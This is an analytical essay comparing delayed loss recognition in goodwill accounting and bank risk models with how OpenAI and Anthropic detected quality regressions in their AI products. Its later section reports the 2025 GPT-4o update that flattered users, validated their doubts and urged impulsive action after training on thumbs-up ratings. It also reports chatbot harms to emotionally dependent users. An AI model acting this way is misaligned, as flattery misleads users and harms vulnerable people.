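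Cost can explain much of why companies use the check. Black, Krupa and Minutti-Meza studied its first three years and found that companies adopted it when full valuations were expensive. These companies did not systematically avoid recording losses, and they recorded more of them than companies that had not adopted the check. Adame and colleagues, whose findings differ, attribute the difference partly to what each study counted. The earlier study included companies that began with the check, saw a problem and went on to a full valuation, while Adame and colleagues counted only companies that stopped at the check.

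About 16% of companies never used the check alone. They paid no more in audit fees than companies that did, and took no longer to file their accounts. The weaker test would have saved them little, although the companies that switched to it may be the ones with expensive valuations.

### Evidence against deliberate avoidance

Beatty, Liao and Weber (2025), in *How Good is Goodwill Accounting?*, dispute that companies avoid write-downs on a large scale. They examined 2,562 American companies from 2011 to 2020. Among companies that had goodwill throughout, goodwill fell from 12.8% to 11.4% of the market value of their assets. If companies had been putting off large write-downs year after year, that share should have grown.

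Beatty and colleagues also found that write-downs follow the share price. Companies with a single business unit recorded one in 30.7% of the years when their book value exceeded their market value, and in 4.8% of other years. For companies reporting a single line of business, they used a regression to explain which companies recorded a write-down, and Shapley values to divide the explained variation among the factors. After setting aside differences between industries and years, market performance accounted for 81% of the explained variation, and factors such as size and profitability for the other 19%. Much of the total variation between companies could still have causes outside the regression.

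Beatty and colleagues next tested whether managers use the discretion that the rules allow to avoid recording losses. Managers may, for example, add a premium to the share price because a buyer would pay extra for control of the whole company. If managers were using this premium to avoid losses, write-downs should be rarer where it makes the difference between passing and failing. They were significantly rarer in only one of the groups tested. Many companies also recorded losses while the gap between market and book value was shrinking but had not closed, even though losses were easier to avoid then.

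Beatty and colleagues criticise the data behind some earlier studies. Databases from before 2001 seldom identify write-downs, so researchers inferred them from changes in goodwill, which can also fall when a company sells a business. Ramanna and Watts counted broad business segments because they could not see the smaller units at which companies test goodwill.

These criticisms weaken comparisons of the old and new rules, but the two studies agree closely on the basic facts. Beatty and colleagues found that 30.7% of single-unit companies recorded a write-down when their market value was below book value, so 69.3% did not. Ramanna and Watts put the share that did not at 69%, and asked why most companies recorded no loss when one was probably due. Beatty and colleagues instead compared these companies with healthier ones, and found write-downs about six times as common among those with low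 market values. A low share price can therefore be the best predictor of a write-down even if most companies with low prices do not record one that year.

Late write-downs can also look well timed in such a comparison, because share prices often stay low for years. Suppose that each year, 31% of the companies still due to record a loss do so. After three years, about a third would still not have recorded it ($0.69^3 \approx 0.33$). Every write-down would come while the share price was low, but many would be late. The real delay is probably shorter, because some companies recover and some never had a loss to record. Beatty and colleagues cite one study that attributes 15% of write-downs to temporary falls in the share price. In another, companies recorded a loss within two years on 65% of the acquisitions that seemed likely to need one. Beatty and colleagues take this as a sign of little opportunism,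 but companies had still recorded no loss on the other 35%.

An older finding seems to contradict the idea of delay altogether. In 1997, the accounting researcher Sudipta Basu showed that profits reflect bad news sooner than good news. His method used share returns to measure the news reaching a company each year:

$$E = a + bR + cD + d(D \times R)$$

Here $E$ is profit relative to the share price, $R$ is the share return and $D$ is 1 if the return is negative and 0 otherwise. When $R$ is positive, $E$ changes by $b$ for each unit of return, and when it is negative, by $b + d$. Basu found that $d$ is positive, so in the year the share price moves, accounts reflect more of a fall than of a rise. Accountants call this conservatism, and the rules encourage it. For example, a company must write down goodwill that has lost value, but may not raise it again if the business recovers.

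Basu compared bad news with good news, whereas the goodwill studies compare the date of a loss with the date when evidence for it appeared. A company could record a loss two years late and still be quicker than it would be with a gain, which it might not record until it sold the business. The studies also cover different items, since total profit includes many losses that outsiders can check, such as a customer's failure to pay, while a goodwill loss depends on the managers' own forecast. Together with the effects of auditors and enforcement, this suggests that companies record bad news fairly promptly when someone else can verify it, but late when they control the estimate. Kothari and colleagues' results can fit with this, because managers have more choice over when to revise a forecast than over whether to record an unpaid bill.

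### What carries over to AI

A score for the quality of an AI system's answers has some of the weaknesses of a goodwill valuation. The score depends on which requests the company tests, who grades the answers and how much each kind of mistake counts, and the company usually decides all three. An average score can also stay the same when a chatbot gets better at common questions but worse at questions about medicines, just as a thriving older business can hide a failing acquisition.

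An AI team can read recent complaints, glance at customer satisfaction and decide that its system does not need a full retest. American managers have had a similar choice about testing goodwill since 2011. The goodwill evidence suggests that most such decisions would be reasonable. The exceptions would be most common when a company was about to raise money or renew a large contract and nobody outside the team was following its work closely. An investigator could check this by fully retesting systems that had passed only an informal review, then comparing the results for those reviewed just before a funding round with the rest.

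Companies face more outside pressure over their accounts than over AI. Auditors examine the accounts, and goodwill is due for testing every year, so managers find it harder to put off a loss indefinitely. Many companies with a website chatbot have no auditor checking its answers and no fixed date for retesting them. Delays with AI could therefore last longer than the one to four years researchers have found for goodwill.

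Investors can also see from the share price that an acquisition is failing long before the accounts show it, so a late write-down does less harm, though Ramanna and Watts note that managers may keep a loss-making business going to avoid one. No public price falls when a chatbot starts giving worse medical advice, and people keep following the advice until somebody notices. Without such a price, researchers also cannot easily identify the AI companies that should have noticed a change and count how many did.

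In one respect, AI companies have less excuse for delay, because they don't need a forecast to detect a change. A goodwill valuation depends on profits that may not arrive for ten years, whereas a company that kept its test cases can run them again and compare the new answers with the old ones. Its managers can still argue about how serious a change is.

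## What happens when banks measure their own risks?

Large banks use statistical models to estimate how likely each borrower is to default. They keep a model for years while borrowers and the economy change, so they have to judge repeatedly whether it still works. Within a year or so, they can compare its predictions with actual defaults. A bank that reports more risk must hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. These features make a bank's risk model a closer parallel to a deployed AI system than a goodwill valuation, which depends on distant profits.

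Regulators multiply each loan by a risk weight and require the bank to hold capital of at least 8% of the result. A $100 million loan with a risk weight of 65% needs $5.2 million of capital. If the bank raises its estimate of the borrower's risk and the weight rises to 76%, the same loan needs $6.1 million. A bank that is short of capital may have to sell new shares or lend less, so it has a reason to prefer the lower estimate. The bank bears this cost only if it reports what it knows, unlike the cost of knowing in the earlier model.

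### Setting money aside for bad loans

Banks also estimate losses for their accounts. A bank that expects some borrowers not to repay deducts a provision from its profit and adds it to a reserve. Under the older rule, it could do this only when it had evidence, such as missed payments, that a loss had probably already occurred.

Suppose a bank makes 1,000 loans of $100,000 and knows from experience that 20 of the borrowers will eventually default, costing it $40,000 each. Under the old rule, it recorded no loss at the start. Under the American rule that large listed banks began to adopt in 2020, it records the whole $800,000 expected loss when it makes the loans. Under the international rule, in force since 2018, it first records only the losses it expects from defaults in the next 12 months, perhaps $160,000. Once a loan's risk has risen significantly, the bank must record the losses it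 expects over the loan's whole life. The bank largely judges for itself when that has happened, and deciding that it has immediately reduces its profit.

Even under the old rule, some banks recorded losses sooner than others. Beatty and Liao (2011), in *Do delays in expected loss recognition affect banks' willingness to lend?*, measured the difference at more than a thousand American banks between 1993 and 2009. They explained each bank's provisions with an equation of this form:

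$$P_t = a + b_1\Delta N_{t-2} + b_2\Delta N_{t-1} + c_1\Delta N_t + c_2\Delta N_{t+1} + \dots$$

Here $P_t$ is the provision in quarter $t$ and $\Delta N$ is the change in loans that borrowers have stopped repaying properly. Beatty and Liao ran the equation without the two $c$ terms and then with them. If adding the terms explained much more of the variation in a bank's provisions, the bank was providing for problem loans as they appeared or even a quarter ahead, but if it explained little more, the bank was delaying its provisions.

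Banks that were quicker to record losses cut their lending less in recessions, and capital shortages restricted their lending less. A bank that puts off recording $50 million of losses in good years may have to record them in a recession, along with new losses, when capital is hardest to raise.

Bushman and Williams (2015), in *Delayed Expected Loss Recognition and the Risk Profile of Banks*, also compared American banks that applied the same accounting rule differently. During recessions, banks that were slower to recognise expected losses faced a higher risk of a severe fall in their share price, especially if they had little capital. Their risk of a severe fall was also more closely tied to that of the banking sector as a whole. Both studies report correlations, and poor management might lead a bank both to recognise losses late and to lend carelessly.

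Under the new rules, banks no longer need evidence that a loss has occurred before they provide for it, but they still control the estimate. Early research finds some improvement. López-Espinosa, Ormazabal and Sakasai reported in 2021 that provisions under the expected-loss rule predicted a bank's future risk better than provisions under the old one. Sehwa Kim and colleagues found that American banks adopting the new rule provided for losses sooner and took more account of local economic conditions. The pandemic began just as the American rule took effect, which makes the rule's effect harder to isolate. In the euro area, Behn and Couaillier found in 2023 that banks still made most of the provision for a failing loan around the time of default.

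### Two estimates for the same borrower

A risk forecast may turn out too low by chance. To isolate the effect of capital rules, researchers need two risk estimates for the same borrower, only one of which affects how much capital a bank must hold. Behn, Haselmann and Vig found such pairs in Germany for *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2021).

From 2007, an international agreement called Basel II allowed banks to set risk weights with their own models. Of the 1,603 German banks in the study, 45 large ones applied to do so. Supervisors approved the models one group of loans at a time, over several years. The banks also estimated default risk for loans whose models were still awaiting approval, but those estimates didn't affect the capital they had to hold. Two banks could therefore estimate the same company's chance of defaulting within a year, one using an approved model and the other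 using a model awaiting approval.

Banks' risk estimates for the same company in the same year were 22–29% lower where those estimates determined the capital requirement. Correcting a typical estimate for that gap would raise the requirement by 12.5–17.5%.

Behn and colleagues also compared the estimates that determined capital with what happened to the borrowers. They sorted the loans into four equal groups by estimated risk.

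| Estimated chance of default | Actual default rate as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100 of unsecured loan, using the estimate | Capital per €100, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, 76% more than they had to hold. The errors were largest for the borrowers that banks rated safest, where lowering an estimate saves the most capital. Banks with less capital also gave lower default estimates for the same company than stronger banks did. The underestimation disappeared among banks with capital above 16.7% of risk-weighted assets.

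The banks charged higher interest on the loans with the lower risk estimates. This suggests that somebody at the banks knew these loans were risky and that the banks failed to tell the supervisor.

However, Behn and colleagues found no sign that banks marked down the risk of existing loans when these moved to the new rule. But estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell further short of actual defaults than estimates for loans made in the year before, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have stopped feeding unfavourable impressions of borrowers into the models. A loan officer who hears that a customer's best manager is leaving has less reason to record it if doing so raises the bank's capital requirement. The formula would then stay as the supervisor approved it, while the information going into it got worse.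 An AI team could produce the same effect by leaving awkward requests out of its tests while keeping its scoring rules unchanged.

In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, and each reports its own estimate of the borrower's risk. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared the estimates of 15 banks on 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013. Some banks consistently reported less risk than the median for the same loan, and these banks tended to have less capital. The estimates of a weakly and a strongly capitalised bank could differ by as much as one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by 33%. Since the median comes from the banks' own estimates, this method would miss any understatement shared by all the banks.

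### Penalties for too many surprises

Trading is a faster test because banks see the results every day. They summarise their trading risk as value at risk (VaR), often defined as the loss they expect to exceed on only one trading day in 100. If a bank's model is accurate, its losses should exceed VaR on two or three of every 250 trading days, and these larger losses are called exceptions.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng's *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017) examined exceptions, the days when a bank's trading loss exceeded its own risk estimate, at large American, Canadian and European banks. A bank had about 1.3 more exceptions in the quarter after its equity capital fell by one standard deviation. An accurate model should produce only about 0.6 a quarter. A bank that has just lost capital may be trading in unusually turbulent markets, which would cause exceptions without any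 bias. But the study also found more underreporting where the capital rules made it more profitable.

Those rules, agreed in 1996, were supposed to make underreporting pointless. In simplified form, they required a bank to hold capital of three times its VaR. The multiplier rose after the fifth exception in a year and reached its maximum of four at the tenth.

Suppose a bank's true VaR is $100 million, so it should hold $300 million. If it reports $80 million and its daily results follow a bell curve, it can expect about eight exceptions a year. The multiplier for eight is 3.75, and $3.75 \times 80 = 300$, so the bank saves nothing once the penalty applies. If it reports only $50 million, it can expect about 30 exceptions, but the multiplier is capped at four, so the bank holds $200 million. Supervisors would presume such a model was faulty and could order the bank to correct it. Until they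 did, the bank would hold a third less capital than it should, so the penalty worked better against small understatements than large ones.

In *Banks' Next Top Model*, Sizova (2022) used hand-collected data on banks' revisions of their risk models to examine how penalties work in practice. She found that the penalties gave banks only weak incentives to improve the models and did not deter misreporting.

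### Could the models simply have been wrong?

Defaults are hard to predict, particularly among safe borrowers, who rarely default. A bank with ten years of data from a calm period could underestimate the risk in good faith.

Honest error alone does not easily explain the German results. Banks had to begin with models that performed well and had plenty of data behind them, so the approved models should have been more accurate. Yet these models' estimates were too low every year until the study ended in 2012, through a downturn and a recovery. Ordinary forecasting mistakes also should not depend on how much capital a bank has.

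Plosser and Santos found that a bank's risk estimates tended to be lower when its capital was lower. They compared each bank with itself over time because weakly capitalised banks might be less cautious in general, which would explain both their low capital and their low estimates. They also found that weak banks' estimates explained less of the interest rates on their loans, whereas optimism should lower a bank's estimates without making them less informative.

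Some of the evidence for a motive is weaker. Behn and colleagues had to infer interest rates from company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of their sample. They also noted in a 2015 draft that a bank with few competitors might charge high rates for reasons unrelated to risk. The German study found the most understatement among safe borrowers, where a small change saves the most capital. The American one found that low capital affected estimates most for risky borrowers, where a bank needs a larger change for the same saving. Banks responding to the capital rules could produce either pattern, so neither result is a strong test of that explanation. The link to a bank's own capital is more convincing because both studies found it.

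Honest mistakes can also produce biased results if people check them selectively. Suppose a bank's models contain 100 mistakes, half of which raise the measured risk by 20% and half of which lower it by 20%. Staff find 80% of the mistakes that cost the bank capital, because managers complain about them, but only 20% of those that save it. Ten mistakes that raise the risk remain, alongside 40 that lower it, and their average effect is

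$$\frac{10 \times 20\% - 40 \times 20\%}{50} = -12\%$$

Nobody has lied or tampered with a model, yet the bank understates its risk because it needs the capital.

### How JPMorgan's measured risk halved

In 2012, a team of traders in London lost JPMorgan Chase at least $6.2 billion. Most of this account comes from two reports published early the next year, one by the bank's own task force and one by a US Senate subcommittee. The traders worked for the Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. They held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default.

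In mid-January 2012, the office exceeded its $95 million VaR limit, and its trades helped push the whole bank over its $125 million limit. Managers temporarily raised both limits. The office had been developing a new VaR model since 2011 because it believed the existing one overstated the risk. Its staff now pressed the bank's model reviewers to hurry, and the reviewers approved the new model on 30 January. It cut the office's measured VaR from $132 million to $66 million, well below the original limit.

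The model ran on spreadsheets, and staff had to copy data between them by hand. One formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of its old and new values, but it divided by their sum instead. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the correct result was $10/105$, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gave $10/210$, or 4.8%. The task force concluded that the error had probably halved the measured volatility, which lowered the VaR. The reviewers had accepted limited testing against past results and had not insisted that the office automate the spreadsheets before using them.

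The traders kept buying, and the debt covered by their portfolio grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March 2012. By mid-March, they were also valuing their positions favourably, and reported losses of $161 million for the year so far. The Senate investigators put those losses at $593 million, using prices midway between what buyers offered and sellers asked.

After losses mounted, a reviewer re-examined the model in early May and found the errors. On 10 May, JPMorgan announced losses of about $2 billion, returned to the old model and corrected the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. In 2013, the bank agreed to pay $920 million in penalties to American and British regulators.

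JPMorgan's measurements showed the office breaching its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times between January and April. In February, a separate model designed to estimate extreme losses over a year gave a figure of $6.3 billion. The office's head of market risk thought the results looked like "garbage". The figure was close to the final loss partly by luck, but it still gave staff a warning about the size of the portfolio. They put it down to a faulty model, so in the terms used for the faulty travel assistant, they looked but failed to conclude.

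The traders' valuations also hid losses, which was a failure to disclose. The spreadsheet error was probably an honest mistake, but the office had good reasons to welcome the lower VaR it produced. The office had exceeded its limit, and the bank had told it to reduce its risk-weighted assets. If the error had doubled the VaR instead, the traders would surely have demanded an explanation the same day.

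### Checking by people who did not build the model

JPMorgan's reviewers were supposed to prevent this. In April 2011, nine months before the breach, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had issued guidance called SR 11-7. It called for independent validation, a check of each model by people who had not built it, did not use it and had no stake in its approval. Validators were expected to examine whether the design made sense, monitor the model in use and compare its predictions with outcomes. They also needed enough influence to get their objections acted on. Banks were expected to review each model at least once a year.

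JPMorgan's model reviewers were organisationally separate from the traders, but they accepted a hurried schedule and limited testing. The German banks had to validate their approved models every year and adjust them when defaults did not match their estimates, but the estimates remained too low.

Few studies isolate the effect of validation, partly because a bank with good validators probably does other things well too. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) found that large American banks whose risk managers had more independence and standing before the financial crisis had lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during it. They measured the strength of the whole risk department, so their results don't show how much validation contributed.

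Outside review has uncovered problems that internal validation left in place. Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank reviewed the internal models of 65 large banks, produced more than 5,000 findings and required changes that increased the affected risk-weighted assets by about 12%, or €275 billion. Some of that increase may reflect the supervisor's caution rather than errors by the banks. In Germany, Behn and colleagues found that banks underestimated risk less for the 0.1% of companies that also had a rating from an outside agency. A supervisor could compare that rating with the bank's estimate.

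American supervisors replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. Banks and their service providers had relied heavily on the old version, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps the idea of "effective challenge" by objective experts with enough independence and standing to bring about change. It still recommends monitoring models in use and comparing their predictions with outcomes, even for models bought from suppliers that withhold the code.

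The new guidance is looser about when and how banks do this. It sets no general expectation of a yearly review, so the frequency depends on the model and its use. It says the quality of validation depends on rigour, not on how the bank organises its risk department. JPMorgan's experience supports that, since a separate group of reviewers approved the faulty model. But it is easier for a supervisor to confirm that reviewers are separate than that they are rigorous. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

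The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, so its specific advice on validation covers a bank's older credit-scoring model but not its customer chatbot. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the excluded systems are new and changing quickly, and announces plans to ask for public comment on how banks use AI. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that general expectations about risk management still apply, so banks can't ignore the risks of these systems.

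The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, partly fills this gap with a framework for the agency's bank examiners. (The title is the OCC's new term for AI in general, following an executive order.) The OCC tells examiners to consider the consequences of a system's failure as well as how advanced it is. A simple program that can move money may need stronger controls than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents. The framework covers testing, independent challenge and performance monitoring.

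Under the framework, banks may monitor for rare, harmful events as well as average performance, and may reassess a system after a material change. Both steps are optional, because the framework creates no enforceable requirements or new expectations for banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains. The framework also allows banks to adapt the frequency and independence of their checks when a supplier continuously updates a model. A bank could take that as a reason to test after every update, or as permission to test less if it would rather not know what has changed.

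## How did AI developers learn that their own products had changed?

A developer that keeps updating a model knows when it made each change, but can still be wrong about the effects. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, have each published detailed accounts of changes that made their products worse. The accounts cover seven changes between April 2025 and April 2026. The companies' own tests flagged almost none of them, and user complaints led to most of the fixes.

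### The update that flattered people

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and all users had it by the next day. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users and flattered them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

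OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to produce more answers that score highly. For this update, it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new score rewarded agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main score that limited sycophancy.

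Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests of maths, coding and conversation. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. In a small trial, ordinary users liked the new version. The only warning came from some expert testers, who felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Despite the testers' impressions, it released the update because trial users had responded well.

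Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a fuller account of that choice in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees said that trial users of the chosen version, known internally as HH, were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. By then, the return rate had become an important measure of success for the product team. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user.

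The two accounts differ on how clearly staff had identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the tone team had set up a channel on the messaging service Slack to discuss it. The article describes the channel before it describes the decision to release, but does not say when the channel was set up. If the channel came first, some staff had already identified the problem that OpenAI later called a blind spot in its tests.

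Users complained right away. OpenAI watched the reaction for two days and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It edited the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, add sycophancy tests, give more weight to expert testers and announce even subtle updates.

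The restored version, called GG, dated from late March and was also too sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, so OpenAI had noticed the problem with GG by the end of April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it chose not to go back to an earlier version because it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default until August, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which was less inclined to validate users.

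### Three faults on Anthropic's servers

In early August 2025, some of Claude's users began to report worse answers. Anthropic found these reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and started to investigate only in late August, when the reports became more frequent and persistent. It traced them to three separate faults, which it describes in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

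One fault, introduced on 5 August, sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a coming feature. It affected about 0.8% of that model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its servers made it far more common. It peaked at 16% of requests during one hour on 31 August. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, their next one usually went there too, so some people had repeated trouble while others had none.

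On 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers caused another fault, which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The last fault appeared at almost the same time and sometimes made a model discard the most probable next word. Anthropic had unknowingly hidden this fault since December 2024 with a workaround for a related problem. Its engineers removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the cause. The same request could then succeed once and fail the next time, and even turning on debugging tools could change the result.

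Some arithmetic shows how well the routing fault could hide. Suppose Claude normally gets 90% of requests right, and misrouting spoils one in ten of the answers that would have been right. If $m$ is the share of requests that go to the wrong server, the overall success rate falls by

$$0.90 \times m \times 0.10$$

When $m$ is 0.8%, the fall is 0.07 percentage points. Anthropic would need about 1.4 million test cases to detect it reliably, using the earlier formula for a well-established baseline. When $m$ peaks at 16%, it would need about 3,500. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and a worse fault would be easier to detect.

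A larger test would still have missed the fault if it had run only on servers that worked properly. Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, which suggests that its earlier tests had not covered them well enough. It also promised more sensitive tests, because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and so passes anyway. Its privacy rules had also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not sent in as feedback.

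Some of the faults might have been easier to catch than this suggests. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on individual pieces of code. A check for Chinese characters in English answers is simple, and Anthropic added one afterwards.

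Anthropic told users about the problem in stages. In a 9 September notice on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), it described two faults, gave their dates and thanked users for detailed reports. It published the full account on 17 September.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Seven months later, Anthropic published a similar report about Claude Code, its tool for programmers. This time, the faults were in the software around the model. Programmers who sent requests directly to Anthropic's models were unaffected.

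Anthropic made the first change deliberately. On 4 March 2026, it lowered the default effort level, which controls how long the model reasons before answering, from high to medium. Users had complained that the tool sometimes thought for so long that it seemed frozen. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the company's tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays for most tasks. Anthropic told users about the change and the reasons for it in a message inside the product.

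Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic first made the effort setting easier to see, but most people kept the default. It restored the higher default effort level on 7 April. Anthropic knew throughout that it had made the change, but it misjudged how much users would mind and took a month to accept that.

On 26 March, Anthropic made a change meant to save users money by deleting Claude's old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a programming error, the tool also deleted the reasoning at every later step of the session, so Claude kept losing its reasons for earlier decisions. The code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated internal experiments made the fault hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions even when staff tested the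 public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

Anthropic made the last change on 16 April, alongside the release of a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. It added an instruction to the system prompt to limit Claude's final answers to 100 words, unless the task required more, and its text between actions to 25 words. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

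A bad score on one test out of many is weak evidence. If a company runs 20 independent tests and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 64% ($1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$). A false alarm is less likely here because the score dropped in two models. Removing one instruction took little effort, and Anthropic did it without waiting for stronger proof.

Anthropic promised to test every change to the system prompt on each model, to release risky changes gradually and to have more of its staff use the same version as customers. The tests it had promised in September 2025 may not have helped with these new faults, because they concerned the servers that run the models and the faults were in Claude Code itself.

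### How long the changes lasted

The table counts days from the start of each change to the start of its reversal or repair. Some repairs took longer to reach everyone.

| Change | Began | First clear sign of trouble | Reversed or fixed | Days | Full public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | 24 April 2025 | Some testers before release, then users | 28 April | 4 | 2 May |
| Claude requests sent to wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | Users | 4 September | 30 | 17 September |
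| Stray characters in Claude's answers | 25 August 2025 | Users, amid mixed complaints | 2 September | 8 | 17 September |
| Claude discarding the likeliest word | 25 August 2025 | Users, amid mixed complaints | 4–12 September, depending on model | 10–18 | 17 September |
| Lower default effort in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | Users | 7 April | 34 | Users told at the time; 23 April |
| Claude Code deleting its reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Users | 10 April | 15 | 23 April |
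| Shorter answers in Claude Code | 16 April 2026 | Broader tests during the investigation | 20 April | 4 | 23 April |

These delays are far shorter than the years that companies took to write down goodwill. The most conspicuous change reached every ChatGPT user within a day, drew complaints at once and lasted four days, while the routing fault, which at first affected less than 1% of requests, lasted a month.

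### Did the companies want to know?

Anthropic's accidental faults took a long time to diagnose mostly because they overlapped, affected different groups of users and were hard to reproduce. Anthropic could have tested more thoroughly, as Hearn's criticism suggests, but the accounts contain no sign that anyone wanted the tests to miss something. The company kept looking after its first attempts to reproduce the faults failed.

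The available record contains no evidence that Anthropic deliberately avoided noticing any of its six changes. It had little to gain from ignorance, because the people receiving bad answers were paying customers who could tell that something was wrong. Fortune (2026) links the success of Claude Code to Anthropic's annualised revenue of $30 billion, more than three times the figure at the end of 2025. Anthropic also denied that it had withheld information from users. The motive might be different for a fault that customers could not see.

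Commercial measures help explain why Anthropic lowered the effort level. It was weighing the quality of answers against speed and how quickly customers used up their allowances. Customers care about these things, and many might have accepted the trade-off. But a company making this kind of decision can easily give speed too much weight, because a delay of several minutes is easy to measure and slightly worse code may not cause trouble until weeks later.

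The best explanation for why OpenAI overlooked GPT-4o's sycophancy is its reliance on commercial measures. The difficulty of detecting sycophancy is a weak explanation, since Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022 and OpenAI's own testers had sensed the problem without one. OpenAI did collect evidence of how people responded to the update, but preference ratings and return rates rise when a chatbot becomes either more useful or more flattering. OpenAI could not tell from the figures which had happened, and it treated them as good news. This is close to the earlier prediction that a team will keep the measures that justified its launch.

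OpenAI was already working on sycophancy tests, and the employees' accounts contain no evidence that it avoided one because it feared the result. Staff raised the concern openly enough for decision-makers to consider it, so this was not a case of the organisational silence described earlier. The decision-makers gave the warning less weight than the numbers, then reversed the update within days once the complaints arrived.

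### Harm that users do not report

Users know something has gone wrong when an English answer contains Chinese characters, but those who become emotionally dependent on a chatbot may think it is working better than ever. Dependent users will probably give it a thumbs-up and return the next day, so complaint and return rates may both look healthy while the harm grows.

OpenAI had early warnings of this problem. In 2020, some users of Replika, an AI companion app that ran on OpenAI's technology, became attached to their companions. Gretchen Krueger, an OpenAI policy researcher, tested how the technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She later told the Times that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

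OpenAI first studied users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT in autumn 2024, with researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and asked 981 people to use the chatbot daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may use ChatGPT more, so this does not prove that it harmed them. Still, the result suggests that a company should be careful about treating heavier use as a sign that a product is helping.

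By March 2025, Altman and other executives were receiving strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails. But the OpenAI team that investigated misuse was searching for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and, as the law requires, child exploitation material. It was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, although OpenAI had been tracking since 2023 how many people used ChatGPT each hour.

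The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases cannot show how common such crises are or how often the chatbot contributed to them. Finding this out requires a systematic sample of conversations, and OpenAI analysed one only after releasing GPT-5 in August 2025. The company already had some way of judging the model's answers by then. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o.

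OpenAI published the sample's results in October 2025 in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. It estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer calculated that, with ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time, this meant about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others. Some people belong to more than one group, and many may have been unwell before they used ChatGPT.

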